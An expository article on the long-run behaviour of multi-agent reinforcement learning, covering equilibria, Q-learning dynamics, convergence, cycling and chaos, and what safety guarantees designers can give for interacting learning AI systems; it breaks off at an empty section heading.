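# Long-run behaviour of multi-agent learning and guaranteed outcomes in AI systems

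## Learning agents, equilibria and kinds of guarantee

Multi-agent learning is the study of systems in which several agents learn at the same time, each from rewards that depend on what the others do. An agent is anything that chooses actions and adjusts its choices based on the results, such as a robot in a warehouse fleet, a bidding program in an advertising auction or a routing program on a shared network. The field draws on reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards by trial and error, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Its basic difficulty is that each agent changes the problem the others face as it learns, so a proof that a given number of agents reach their goals may not hold for a larger number.

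### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, a list of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

An agent's strategy is the set of probabilities with which it plays its actions, and a joint strategy lists one strategy for every agent. Payoffs are then averages over the possible outcomes. If one agent cooperates half the time and the other a quarter of the time, independently, the first agent's average payoff is 1.375 per round and the second's is 2.625.

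A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives an agent 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is worse for both agents than mutual cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium in this game chooses a total payoff of 2 over 6.

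A game is zero-sum when the payoffs always add up to zero. The standard example is matching pennies, in which each agent shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whichever sides they show, one agent would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium has both agents showing heads with probability one half. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents can randomise their choices.

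A general-sum game puts no restriction on the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is one example, and another shows the difficulty of having several equilibria with different payoffs. Two people each choose opera or football. They get nothing if they go to different places. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if both go to the football, these payoffs swap. Going together to either place is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each independently picks their favourite with probability 2/3, so they miss each other five times in nine and earn only 2/3 each on average. Knowing that the agents reached an equilibrium in this game therefore doesn't tell us whether they met or how much each earned.

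Two-agent zero-sum games avoid that ambiguity because all their equilibria give a given agent the same payoff. This is not guaranteed with more agents. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that zero-sum games on networks can have a continuum of equilibria with different payoffs.

### Why a second learner breaks the proof

A single reinforcement learner faces a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the reward and next state that follow each action. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts optimally, with later rewards counting for less. For example, suppose a robot is one step from its goal, and each attempt to take that step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each round of delay multiplies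 rewards by 0.9. The value V of the robot's position must then satisfy V = 0.8 + 0.18V. Substituting a guess for V into the right-hand side gives a new estimate with 0.18 times the error, so repeated substitution converges to about 0.976 from any starting guess.

The general proof works the same way. Recomputing all the values from the old ones is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed factor. So exactly one set of values stays unchanged when recomputed, and repeated recomputing converges to it. A learner that has only sampled experience can also converge to it, though more slowly, if it explores enough. But Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that there is no global guarantee of convergence once the learner stops keeping a separate number for each state and action, as happens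 when it uses a neural network instead.

The proof still holds with other agents present if their strategies are fixed. They are then part of the environment, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-learner problem whose solution is its best response to them. If the other agents also learn, their strategies change, and the remaining agent's estimates can become outdated. Suppose that in matching pennies the second agent shows heads 70% of the time. Heads is then worth 0.4 to the first agent and tails −0.4, so the first agent shifts towards heads. The second agent starts losing and cuts heads to 30%. The two values swap signs, but the first agent's estimates still reflect the old strategy.

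So the fixed point that each learner is approaching moves as the others learn. The contraction property no longer holds, so a unique solution is no longer guaranteed. In general, there is also no single quantity that all the agents jointly increase and that could be used for a replacement proof. The lack of a proof does not mean that learning fails. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) observe in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that reinforcement learning with several agents often works well in practice.

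### The learning rule and its equation

Much of the theory concerns one simple rule, a version of Q-learning for agents that play the same game over and over. Each agent keeps a score Q for each of its actions i and updates it every round:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \alpha\, r_i(t)$$

Here $r_i(t)$ is the agent's expected reward from action i against the others' current strategies, and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The score is a weighted average of past rewards that gives older rewards less weight. With α = 0.1, a reward from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

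The agent turns scores into probabilities by the softmax rule:

$$x_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/T}}$$

As the exploration rate T grows, the agent comes closer to playing all actions equally often, whatever their scores. With scores of 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails, an agent with T = 1 shows heads 69% of the time, and one with T = 0.2 shows it 98% of the time. As T approaches 0, the probability that the agent plays the action with the best score approaches 1.

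Putting the update into the softmax rule removes the scores. The new probability of action i is proportional to $x_i^{1-\alpha}e^{\alpha r_i/T}$, so the logarithm of $x_i$ changes each round by $(\alpha/T)(r_i - T\ln x_i)$, less an amount that is the same for every action and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Letting the steps shrink, and rescaling time to absorb the factor α/T, gives a continuous equation:

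$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \left(r_i - \bar r\right) + T\sum_j x_j \ln\frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the probability of action i, and $\bar r$ is the agent's average reward under its current strategy. Each action of each agent has one such equation. Together, these equations make up the learning dynamics, the rule by which all the agents' strategies jointly change over time.

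The first term on the right raises the probability of actions that do better than average. The second pulls the agent towards playing every action. If an agent plays two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and T = 1, the second term adds 1.98 to the growth rate of the rare action and subtracts 0.22 from that of the common one. The pull on an action grows without limit as its probability falls towards zero, so an exploring agent never abandons an action entirely.

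The equation is an idealisation. Garrido-Merchán notes that it is exact in the limit only for agents that update the scores of all their actions every round, and is an approximation for the more usual agent, which updates only the score of the action it has just taken. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, justify using expected rewards by supposing that each agent plays many rounds between changes of strategy.

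When T = 0, the second term vanishes, leaving the replicator equation of population biology, in which $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in a population and $r_i$ is its fitness. Types with above-average fitness increase their share.

With T above zero, the dynamics come to rest where the two terms cancel for every action of every agent:

$$x_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

This is the softmax rule again, except that the rewards now depend on the agents' own strategies. A joint strategy that satisfies it is called a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In a QRE, better actions get more probability, but every action gets some. Leonardos and colleagues show that every game has at least one QRE, and that QREs are the only resting points at which every action has some probability. Joint strategies in which each agent plays a single action are also resting points, but trivially, because under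 this equation an action with zero probability stays at zero.

A QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium as T falls. Garrido-Merchán computes the path for a zero-sum game in which both agents, at the Nash equilibrium, play their first action with probability 0.4. At T = 1 the QRE probabilities are 0.489 and 0.391, at T = 0.2 they are 0.418 and 0.387, and at T = 0.01 they are 0.401 and 0.399. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, bound the difference for any game. At a QRE, the most an agent could gain by deviating alone is

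$$T\left(\max_i \ln x_i - \sum_i x_i \ln x_i\right)$$

For an agent with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and T = 0.1, this is 0.022. Low exploration thus keeps the resting point close to a Nash equilibrium, but it can also prevent learning from ever settling there, as the behaviours below show.

Some papers use experience-weighted attraction learning, a close relative of Q-learning that has a rate of memory loss α and an intensity of choice β. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ratio α/β plays the role of T in this kind of learning.

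### Four long-run behaviours

Once the dynamics have run for a long time, the strategies do one of four things.

The agents' strategies may approach the same fixed point from every start, or they may approach one of several fixed points depending on where they start. For example, two agents who both lean slightly towards the opera at first end up there every night. The strategies may also cycle. Under the replicator equation, a population playing rock-paper-scissors against itself keeps the product of its three probabilities constant, so a population that starts at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 travels repeatedly round a closed loop. Finally, the strategies may be chaotic, which means that they stay within bounds but never settle or repeat, and tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Chaotic strategies are therefore hard to predict far ahead, unlike a cycle, even though the equation contains no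 element of chance.

Which of these occurs depends on the game and the exploration rate. Chan and colleagues drew payoffs at random, held each game fixed, and ran Q-learning from random starting strategies. With enough exploration, learning always converged to a single fixed point. Below a critical exploration rate, learning had several fixed points when the agents' payoffs tended to rise together, sometimes cycled when the payoffs were unrelated, and became chaotic when one agent's gain tended to be another's loss. These are tendencies across many random games and may not hold in any particular one.

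The behaviours are also easy to mistake for one another. In the rock-paper-scissors loop the average payoff stays at zero, so an engineer who plots reward against time sees a flat line and may conclude that learning has finished. The opposite mistake happens too. Kianercy and Galstyan analysed every game with two agents and two actions, and concluded that the cycles described in an earlier report were probably slow convergence.

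### What a designer could promise

Convergence, strictly, means that the strategies themselves approach a fixed point and stay there. Researchers also prove weaker things, and one of these needs a definition. An agent's regret after N rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, with the other agents' actions left as they were:

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[u(a, \text{others' actions at } t) - u(\text{all actions at } t)\right]$$

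where u is the agent's payoff. Regret is small, in the sense that matters here, if it grows more slowly than N, so that the regret per round shrinks to nothing.

The main kinds of guarantee, from the strongest statement about where learning ends up to the weakest, are these:

1. The strategies converge to one known point from every start. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, prove a result of this kind for agents on a network: under a condition on exploration, payoffs and the pattern of connections, there is a single QRE and learning reaches it. A designer could compute that point before switching the system on and promise how often each action will occur in the long run, with whatever costs or accident rates follow from it. The promise concerns certainty, not quality. In the prisoner's dilemma with little exploration, the known point is close to mutual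 defection.

2. The strategies converge to some equilibrium. The designer could promise that the system will settle and that no agent will then have much to gain by deviating alone, but not which equilibrium it will be. To promise anything about payoffs, the designer would have to check every equilibrium or control where learning starts.

3. The strategies keep moving but their average over time converges. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, point out that in zero-sum games on networks some learning rules reach an equilibrium and others do so only on average. Two agents that cycle for ever in matching pennies can still show heads half the time overall. A designer could promise long-run frequencies, such as each machine's share of the work over a year, but nothing about a given afternoon. Averages can mislead about payoffs as well.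 A couple who alternate between opera and football earn 1.5 each per night, while two people who each toss a coin have the same average strategies and earn 0.75.

4. Each agent's regret stays small. The designer could promise an agent's owner that no single action, played throughout, would have done noticeably better against what the others in fact did. The outcome may still be poor for everyone: two agents that always defect have no regret at all. It may also hide a pattern that a cleverer agent could exploit. If two agents always show the same sign in rock-paper-scissors, using all three equally often, both have zero regret, yet either could win every round by replacing the sign it was about to play with the one that beats it.

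5. The strategies never leave a safe set. Such a set is called a trapping region, and the designer could promise a limit that holds at every moment, for instance that no robot will ever enter a shared aisle with more than a stated probability.

The last guarantee doesn't specify where the agents' strategies will settle, but it is the only one that covers their behaviour before then. Under the first four, strategies can still pass through joint behaviour that the designer would never have allowed, even if they eventually settle at a known and harmless point. If one bad action is enough to do serious damage, the last guarantee may be more useful than the first.

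## The safety argument for studying where learning leads

These guarantees matter for AI safety because of a short argument:

1. A system that keeps learning after its release is not fixed when its developers test it.
2. Its eventual behaviour depends on the joint learning dynamics, because the other agents' changes alter the rewards it learns from.
3. So a promise that it will reach a predetermined goal needs a result about those dynamics.

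Suppose a delivery robot gives way at narrow doorways in 95% of tests. Once it shares a building with other learning robots, they learn that it gives way and stop slowing down for it. The delivery robot then has to wait longer at each doorway, so it learns to push through. The test accurately measured the robot's original strategy, but the robot no longer follows that strategy.

### Who makes the argument

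The most demanding form of the safety argument comes from researchers on learning in games. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-agent Q-learning Dynamics*, call convergence imperative for safe and reliable machine learning. They also want the equilibrium to be unique, so that the outcome doesn't depend on where learning starts and the desired behaviour persists after a disturbance.

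The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a broader version of the argument in February 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics", which arise when agents adapt to one another, among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents dangerous. One of its examples is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Auctioneers choose this format because each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But automated bidders that learn from one another can fail to settle on bidding their true values, which defeats the purpose of the format.

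Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring, forced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, and limits on how often agents update or how many may interact. They do not ask for a proof of convergence. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learners, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time.

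Funders took up the argument in 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million for researchers, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The announcement points out that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, although millions of agents from different organisations will soon interact and must do so "safely and predictably". Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for models that predict how a population's volatility varies with its size, diversity and pattern of connections. It puts most weight on realistic test environments, so the funders seem to accept the two premises but to want mainly measurements rather than theorems.

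### What a guarantee is relative to

Some researchers want more assurance than testing can give, and call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often accidents happen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research area, and notes that verifiable world models are still hard to build.

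Guarantees are even harder to provide when other agents are learning. Suppose two robots share an aisle, and the specification allows both to be in it at once in at most 2% of rounds. Our robot enters in 10% of rounds. In the world model, the other robot enters in 15%, so if they decide independently, they meet in 1.5% of rounds and the verifier approves. The other robot then learns to enter in 40% of rounds, and they meet in 4%, which is above the limit. The proof was valid, but it relied on a world model that is no longer accurate.

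A designer could add the other robot's learning rule to the world model. The verifier would then have to work out which combinations of strategies the two robots could reach as they learn, which is the kind of result about learning dynamics that the safety argument needs. The designer can do this only if they know the rule, and the other robot may belong to another company. Hammond and colleagues warn that many convergence results rest on the unrealistic assumption that all the agents learn in much the same way.

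Alternatively, the designer could assume nothing about how the other robot behaves. In the worst case it is always in the aisle, so our robot may enter in only 2% of rounds. That limit holds whatever the other robot learns, and proving it requires no theory of learning. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, since some guarantees hold whatever the other agents do. But such guarantees can be restrictive, and here the robot has to give up four-fifths of its trips.

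A compromise is to give every robot a limit and assume that the others respect theirs. If each robot independently enters in at most 14% of rounds, they meet in less than 2% of rounds. *VACS* (2026) takes this approach for groups of reasoning agents. Each agent gets a filter that replaces unacceptable actions and assumes that the other agents obey their own filters. The guarantee covers only agents that act in lock-step rounds, not those that update at different times.

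Limits on individual agents can also miss what agents do together. If both robots respond to the same signal, they could meet in 14% of rounds without either breaking its limit. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when it requires two other capabilities and each agent has one of them. Checking the agents separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe. The proof doesn't involve learning, so this problem would remain even if every agent's strategy were fixed.

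The designer could also keep correcting the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while also building a simplified version of it that a verifier can analyse. A robot built this way would eventually detect the change in the other robot's behaviour, but until then it would be relying on a proof that assumes the old behaviour.

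### Whether deployed systems keep learning

An AI system can still be learning during testing even if part of it is fixed. A Q-learning agent, for example, runs a fixed program and learns by updating a table of scores. Many deployed language models have fixed weights, meaning that the numbers their developers set in training don't change in use, but agents built on these models have several other things that can serve the same purpose as the table.

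The first is context, the text that a model reads before it acts. A model that reads a record of past rounds may, for example, stop cooperating with an agent that has cheated it twice. This learning is lost when the context is cleared, unless the agent keeps notes for later sessions. Hammond and colleagues also point to methods that evolve the prompts and software around a model, which can change its behaviour faster than retraining does.

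Developers also retrain and replace models based on their performance. If users drop assistants that do badly and adopt ones that do well, each version's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its results against the others. The replicator equation describes this kind of change, even though no individual model learns.

A company can make the premise false for its own system, but only by fixing the weights and the prompt, storing no memories and clearing the context after each task. Tests would then remain valid until the next release if they covered the situations other agents later create, which is hard to ensure when those agents are learning. Interaction can be unstable even without learning. Hammond and colleagues mention a demonstration in which GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, connected in a loop, produced either stable or unstable outputs depending on the initial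 input.

So the premise is true of many language-model agents, but the Q-learning equation may not describe them. Nobody has derived an equation for how an agent's notes change its strategy. Experiments are needed to find out whether populations of such agents behave as the theory predicts. Model cards, the usual documentation, don't help much here because, as Hammond and colleagues note, they describe a system frozen before its release.

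### Settling in the wrong place

Even a proof of convergence may not give the designer what they want. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent cooperates with probability y, defecting earns 1 + y more than cooperating. Subtracting the learning equation for one action from that for the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_D}{x_C} = 1 + y - T\ln\frac{x_D}{x_C}$$

where $x_D$ and $x_C$ are the agent's probabilities of defecting and cooperating. Without exploration, the right-hand side is always at least 1, so the odds of defecting grow without limit. Two agents that begin by cooperating 99% of the time still end up defecting. With T = 0.2, they come to rest cooperating in about 0.65% of rounds and earning 1.02 each, when they could have had 3.

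Goals in safety work are often about events over time, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study agents that each have such a goal and a required minimum probability of achieving it. A small program tracks each episode and gives the agent a reward of 1 at the end if it achieved the goal, so the agent's average reward equals its probability of success. The researchers show that agents can reach an equilibrium of this game and still miss the required probabilities.

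Adalat and colleagues' clearest example is a pursuit game on a slippery grid. A guard must catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, and the intruder must escape with probability at least 0.5. They calculate that the intruder can hold the guard to a success rate of about 0.13, whatever the guard does. They count a joint strategy as an equilibrium if no agent can gain more than 0.05 by deviating, so the guard's success rate is at most 0.18 at any equilibrium. If it were higher, the intruder would gain more than 0.05 by switching to its best defence. The guard therefore misses its 0.3 target at every equilibrium, and more training can't help.

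When several equilibria exist, the choice between them also matters. Nash-Q, the researchers' only learner with a convergence proof, picks the equilibrium with the highest total value at each step. One agent's high probability of success can therefore offset another's low one, leaving the second agent short of its target. The proof was also of little practical use because Nash-Q finished only the simplest of the eight games, a repeated choice between hunting stag and hare, and ran past the 96-hour limit on the other seven.

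Adalat and colleagues therefore check the goals separately. They freeze the learned strategies, run n fresh episodes and count the successes. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability differs from the observed frequency by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.043. In a coin-collecting game, an agent that needed a success rate of 0.4 achieved 0.503, so it passes by more than the margin. In an apple-harvesting game, an agent that needed 0.8 achieved 0.817, which is within the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

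This check works however the agents learned, and it doesn't require them to be at an equilibrium, which is harder to verify. In the pursuit game, the learned intruder escaped in practically every test episode. A guard that could secure 0.13 should then have been able to improve, but a search by further training found no improvement. The researchers acknowledge that their search can't certify an equilibrium, and learning seems to have stalled at a point that isn't one. The success rates are more reliable, but only while the strategies stay fixed. If the agents resume learning, the designer again needs to know which strategies they could reach.

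### Earning more without settling

Convergence isn't always necessary for a good result either. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) analyses a game with three agents in a ring, each of which chooses heads or tails. An agent's payoff depends on its own choice and that of the agent before it. It gets nothing if the two match, 1 if it chose heads and the other chose tails, and M if it chose tails and the other chose heads, where M is at least 1.

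At the only Nash equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability 1/(M+1), and together they earn 3M/(M+1). For M = 9, each shows heads a tenth of the time and they earn 2.7 in total. Three agents can't all differ from the one before, so they do best when only one pair matches. The payoffs are then M, 1 and 0 in some order, which add up to 10 for M = 9.

Agents that learn by the replicator equation approach this best total without settling. The agent with the matching choice earns nothing, so it switches. The next agent then matches and switches in turn, and the pattern travels round the ring in a cycle of six steps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this happens for M of at least 7, from any start at which the agents play both actions, except when all three have the same probability of heads. The ratio between the two totals grows roughly as M/3, so, as Ligett and Piliouras (2011) put it,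 learners can do arbitrarily better than the best equilibrium.

Hussain and colleagues prove a more general result for networks in which each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. If each agent's regret per round goes to zero and the agents' average strategies converge to an equilibrium, then the total payoff, averaged over time, is at least the total at that equilibrium.

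The proof starts from small regret, which means that in the long run each agent earns at least as much as it would have by always playing its own average strategy. Each payoff comes from a game between two agents, so that average strategy would have earned the same against a neighbour's changing play as against the neighbour's average. Together, the agents therefore earn at least the total they would get if they all played their average strategies, which is the equilibrium total. Anything above that comes from coordination over time, as with the couple who alternate between opera and football.

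In *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets*, Czechowski and Piliouras (2021) obtain a similar guarantee, under simple conditions, for games such as the ring of three, in which each agent's payoff depends on only one other agent.

These results concern totals across agents, which can hide how individual agents do. Hussain and colleagues point out that one agent may lose consistently while the others gain, and that at some moments every agent may do worse than at equilibrium. In the ring, some agent is earning almost nothing at nearly every moment. These periods of low earnings get longer with each cycle, because the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1, and under the replicator equation an action takes longer to return the closer its probability has come to 0. If the agents were hospitals sharing ambulances, for example, one hospital could go without even while the total was high.

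Making agents settle can lower their total payoff, so a designer who wants a predictable system may have to accept worse overall results. Hussain and colleagues raised the exploration rate in a ring game like this one and in a three-agent variant of another well-known game. The strategies stopped cycling and converged, but the total payoff fell. It also fell on average across 35 randomly generated games with five or seven agents, though not in every game.

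### How long the long run takes

Convergence proofs often give no bound on how long convergence takes. In Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.01, a score takes 69 rounds to close half the gap to its final value and 458 rounds to close 99% of it, even if the rewards have stopped changing. For warehouse robots that update their strategies once a night, 458 rounds is fifteen months. By then the operator will probably have added robots, changed the software or rearranged the shelves, and each change gives the agents a different game with a different resting point. Hammond and colleagues warn that even a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, can abruptly alter how the whole system behaves.

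The results showing that totals can be higher without convergence have the same weakness. They describe averages over unlimited time, and learners may at first earn less than they would at equilibrium. Fast systems have the opposite problem. A trading program that updates a thousand times a second gets through 458 rounds in under half a second, so it reaches its long-run behaviour before anyone can step in.

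## Proofs for two players

The best-established results about joint learning concern two agents in a zero-sum game. There, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its user a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. If both agents have small regret, their strategies approach an equilibrium, at least on average.

### What an equilibrium strategy secures

Let u(x, y) be the first agent's payoff when the agents use strategies x and y, so that the second agent gets −u(x, y). Suppose that x* and y* form an equilibrium, and call the first agent's payoff there v. The second agent can't gain by leaving y*, which means that it can't push the first agent's payoff below v:

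$$u(x^*, y) \ge v \quad\text{for every } y$$

By the same reasoning, y* holds the first agent to at most v, whatever that agent does, and v is called the value of the game. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) stress in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that the first agent secures v whatever the second agent plays, so it needs no theory of how its opponent learns. In matching pennies the value is 0. An agent that shows heads with probability 1/2 breaks even on average against a program that has studied it for years, but also against a beginner.

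Strategies from different equilibria also form an equilibrium when paired. Suppose a game has two equilibria with values v and w, and the first agent plays its strategy from one while the second plays its strategy from the other. The first agent's strategy guarantees it at least v, and the second agent's strategy limits the first agent to at most w, so v is no larger than w. Swapping the equilibria shows that w is no larger than v. The values are therefore equal, the first agent gets exactly v, and neither agent can gain by switching. Two companies could train their programs separately and put them in the same game without first agreeing on an equilibrium.

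### From small regret to equilibrium

Agents often don't know the payoffs, so they can't compute an equilibrium and have to learn. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies over N rounds. If the first agent had played x throughout, it would have earned $N\,u(x, \bar y)$, because its payoff depends linearly on the opponent's strategy. The two regrets are therefore

$$R_1 = N\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \sum_t u(x_t,y_t), \qquad R_2 = \sum_t u(x_t,y_t) - N\min_y u(\bar x, y)$$

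One agent's actual payoff is the other's loss, so the two sums cancel when we add the regrets:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) = \frac{R_1+R_2}{N}$$

The left side is the duality gap. It equals the first agent's best gain from deviating from the average strategies plus the second agent's best gain, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. If each agent has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, neither could gain more than 0.02 per round by deviating. Freund and Schapire published this classic result in 1999, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves it for zero-sum networks too.

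Part of the guarantee holds whether or not the opponent learns. The strategy x* would have earned at least v per round against any opponent, so an agent with regret $R_1$ over $N$ rounds earned at least $v - R_1/N$ per round.

Agents that follow the replicator equation have small regret. The growth rate of an action's probability $x_i$ is the action's reward minus the agent's average reward. Adding this up from time 0 to time $t$ gives $\ln x_i(t) - \ln x_i(0)$, which is the amount by which always playing that action would have beaten the agent's actual play. A probability can't exceed 1, so this amount is at most $\ln(1/x_i(0))$. An agent that starts with probability 1/2 on each of two actions therefore never has a regret above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however long it plays and whatever its opponent does. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras,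 2017) proves bounds of this kind for a family of learning rules in which the agent maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies.

### Matching pennies in full

The derivation covers only averages, and matching pennies shows how differently the strategies themselves can behave. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second agents show heads. Showing heads rather than tails earns the first agent an extra 4y − 2 and the second agent an extra −(4x − 2), so the replicator equations are

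$$x' = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad y' = -y(1-y)(4x-2)$$

Now consider the product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). It is largest, at 0.0625, when both agents play half and half, and it falls to zero as either agent approaches a single action. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln H = (1-2x)(4y-2) - (1-2y)(4x-2) = 0$$

so H never changes. Suppose that play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, where H = 0.04. The second agent loses when it shows heads, so y falls, and it reaches 0.2 as x comes down to 0.5. Then x falls to 0.2 while y climbs back to 0.5, y rises to 0.8 while x recovers, and play returns to its starting point. It repeats this loop for ever.

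The average over a loop is still the equilibrium. The quantity ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 4y − 2 and returns to its starting value after one loop, so 4y − 2 averages zero and y averages one half. The same argument shows that x averages one half. The first agent's payoff, (2x − 1)(2y − 1), varies between −0.2 and 0.2 and also averages zero.

The choice between deploying the average strategy and the latest one then matters a great deal. If the designer stops the learning at x = 0.8 and releases that strategy, an opponent that always shows tails wins 0.6 per round indefinitely, whereas the average strategy has an expected loss of zero. If the agent instead keeps learning from that point, the regret bound limits its total loss to ln 5, or about 1.61.

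Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that such cycling is general. If a two-agent zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, then almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. In other zero-sum games, agents drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each agent plays a single action. Learners that settle and learners that cycle may have equally small regret, so measuring regret can't distinguish them.

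Exploration stops the cycling. It adds −T ln(x/(1 − x)) to the growth term for x and a matching term for y, and the rate of change of ln H becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln H = T\left[(2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + (2y-1)\ln\frac{y}{1-y}\right]$$

In each product the two factors have the same sign, so H rises until both agents play each action half the time. Near that point, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to $e^{-Tt}$. With T = 0.1 the distance halves every 6.9 units of time, slightly more than one loop, and with T = 0.01 it halves every eleven loops.

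One exploring agent is enough here, because its term alone keeps pushing H up. Leonardos and colleagues saw the same in simulations of an asymmetric version of the game, although the agent that didn't explore sometimes ended up playing a single action. They also prove the general result, using the divergence between the QRE p and the current strategies x:

$$D = \sum_k\sum_i p_{ki}\ln\frac{p_{ki}}{x_{ki}}$$

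where k runs over the agents and i over their actions. In matching pennies D is −½ ln(16H), so a rising H means a falling D. Leonardos and colleagues show that in any two-agent zero-sum game in which both agents explore at rate T, D falls at least as fast as $e^{-Tt}$. There is exactly one QRE, and learning reaches it from every start at which all actions have some probability.

This is the strongest kind of guarantee, convergence to one known point. In most games, however, the QRE differs from the Nash equilibrium, and lowering T to bring them closer also slows convergence. Leonardos and colleagues suggest lowering T gradually, so that the strategies stay close to the QRE as it moves.

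### When agents learn in steps

Real agents update in steps. The stepwise version of the replicator equation is the multiplicative weights update, in which an agent multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\varepsilon r_i}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The step size ε controls how fast it learns. In matching pennies, each step moves the agents' log odds in a straight line, but the replicator equation's loop curves, so they land slightly outside it. With ε = 0.5, the first step from x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 reduces H from 0.04 to 0.0366, and play spirals outwards from there.

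Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, prove that under mild conditions this rule is chaotic in zero-sum games, because small differences between starting points grow exponentially. From some starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, both agents will at times play a single action almost exclusively. Cheung and Piliouras also show that learning will almost always eventually leave any set of acceptable strategies that excludes the extremes, so no such set can be a trapping region. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that agents that learn from randomly sampled actions also drift to the extremes in every non-trivial two-agent zero-sum game.

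The average strategies can converge to equilibrium even when play itself does not. Bailey and Piliouras study gradient descent, another rule from the same family, in zero-sum games with two actions each and an equilibrium that uses both. After a finite number of rounds, at least one agent is always playing a single action. But each loop adds a limited amount of regret, and the loops get longer, so that k loops take on the order of k² rounds. Regret therefore grows like the square root of the number of rounds, and the average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium.

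Exploration can cancel the outward drift if the steps are small enough. For the Q-learning rule with learning rate α, a short calculation for matching pennies shows that each round multiplies a small distance from half and half by

$$\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + (\alpha/T)^2}$$

This is below 1 only if α is less than 2T²/(1 + T²). The learning rate must therefore be below 0.4 at T = 0.5 and below about 0.02 at T = 0.1. Solutions of the continuous equation converge at any positive T, so a designer who relied on it alone could choose a learning rate that makes the system unstable.

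### Rules whose strategies converge

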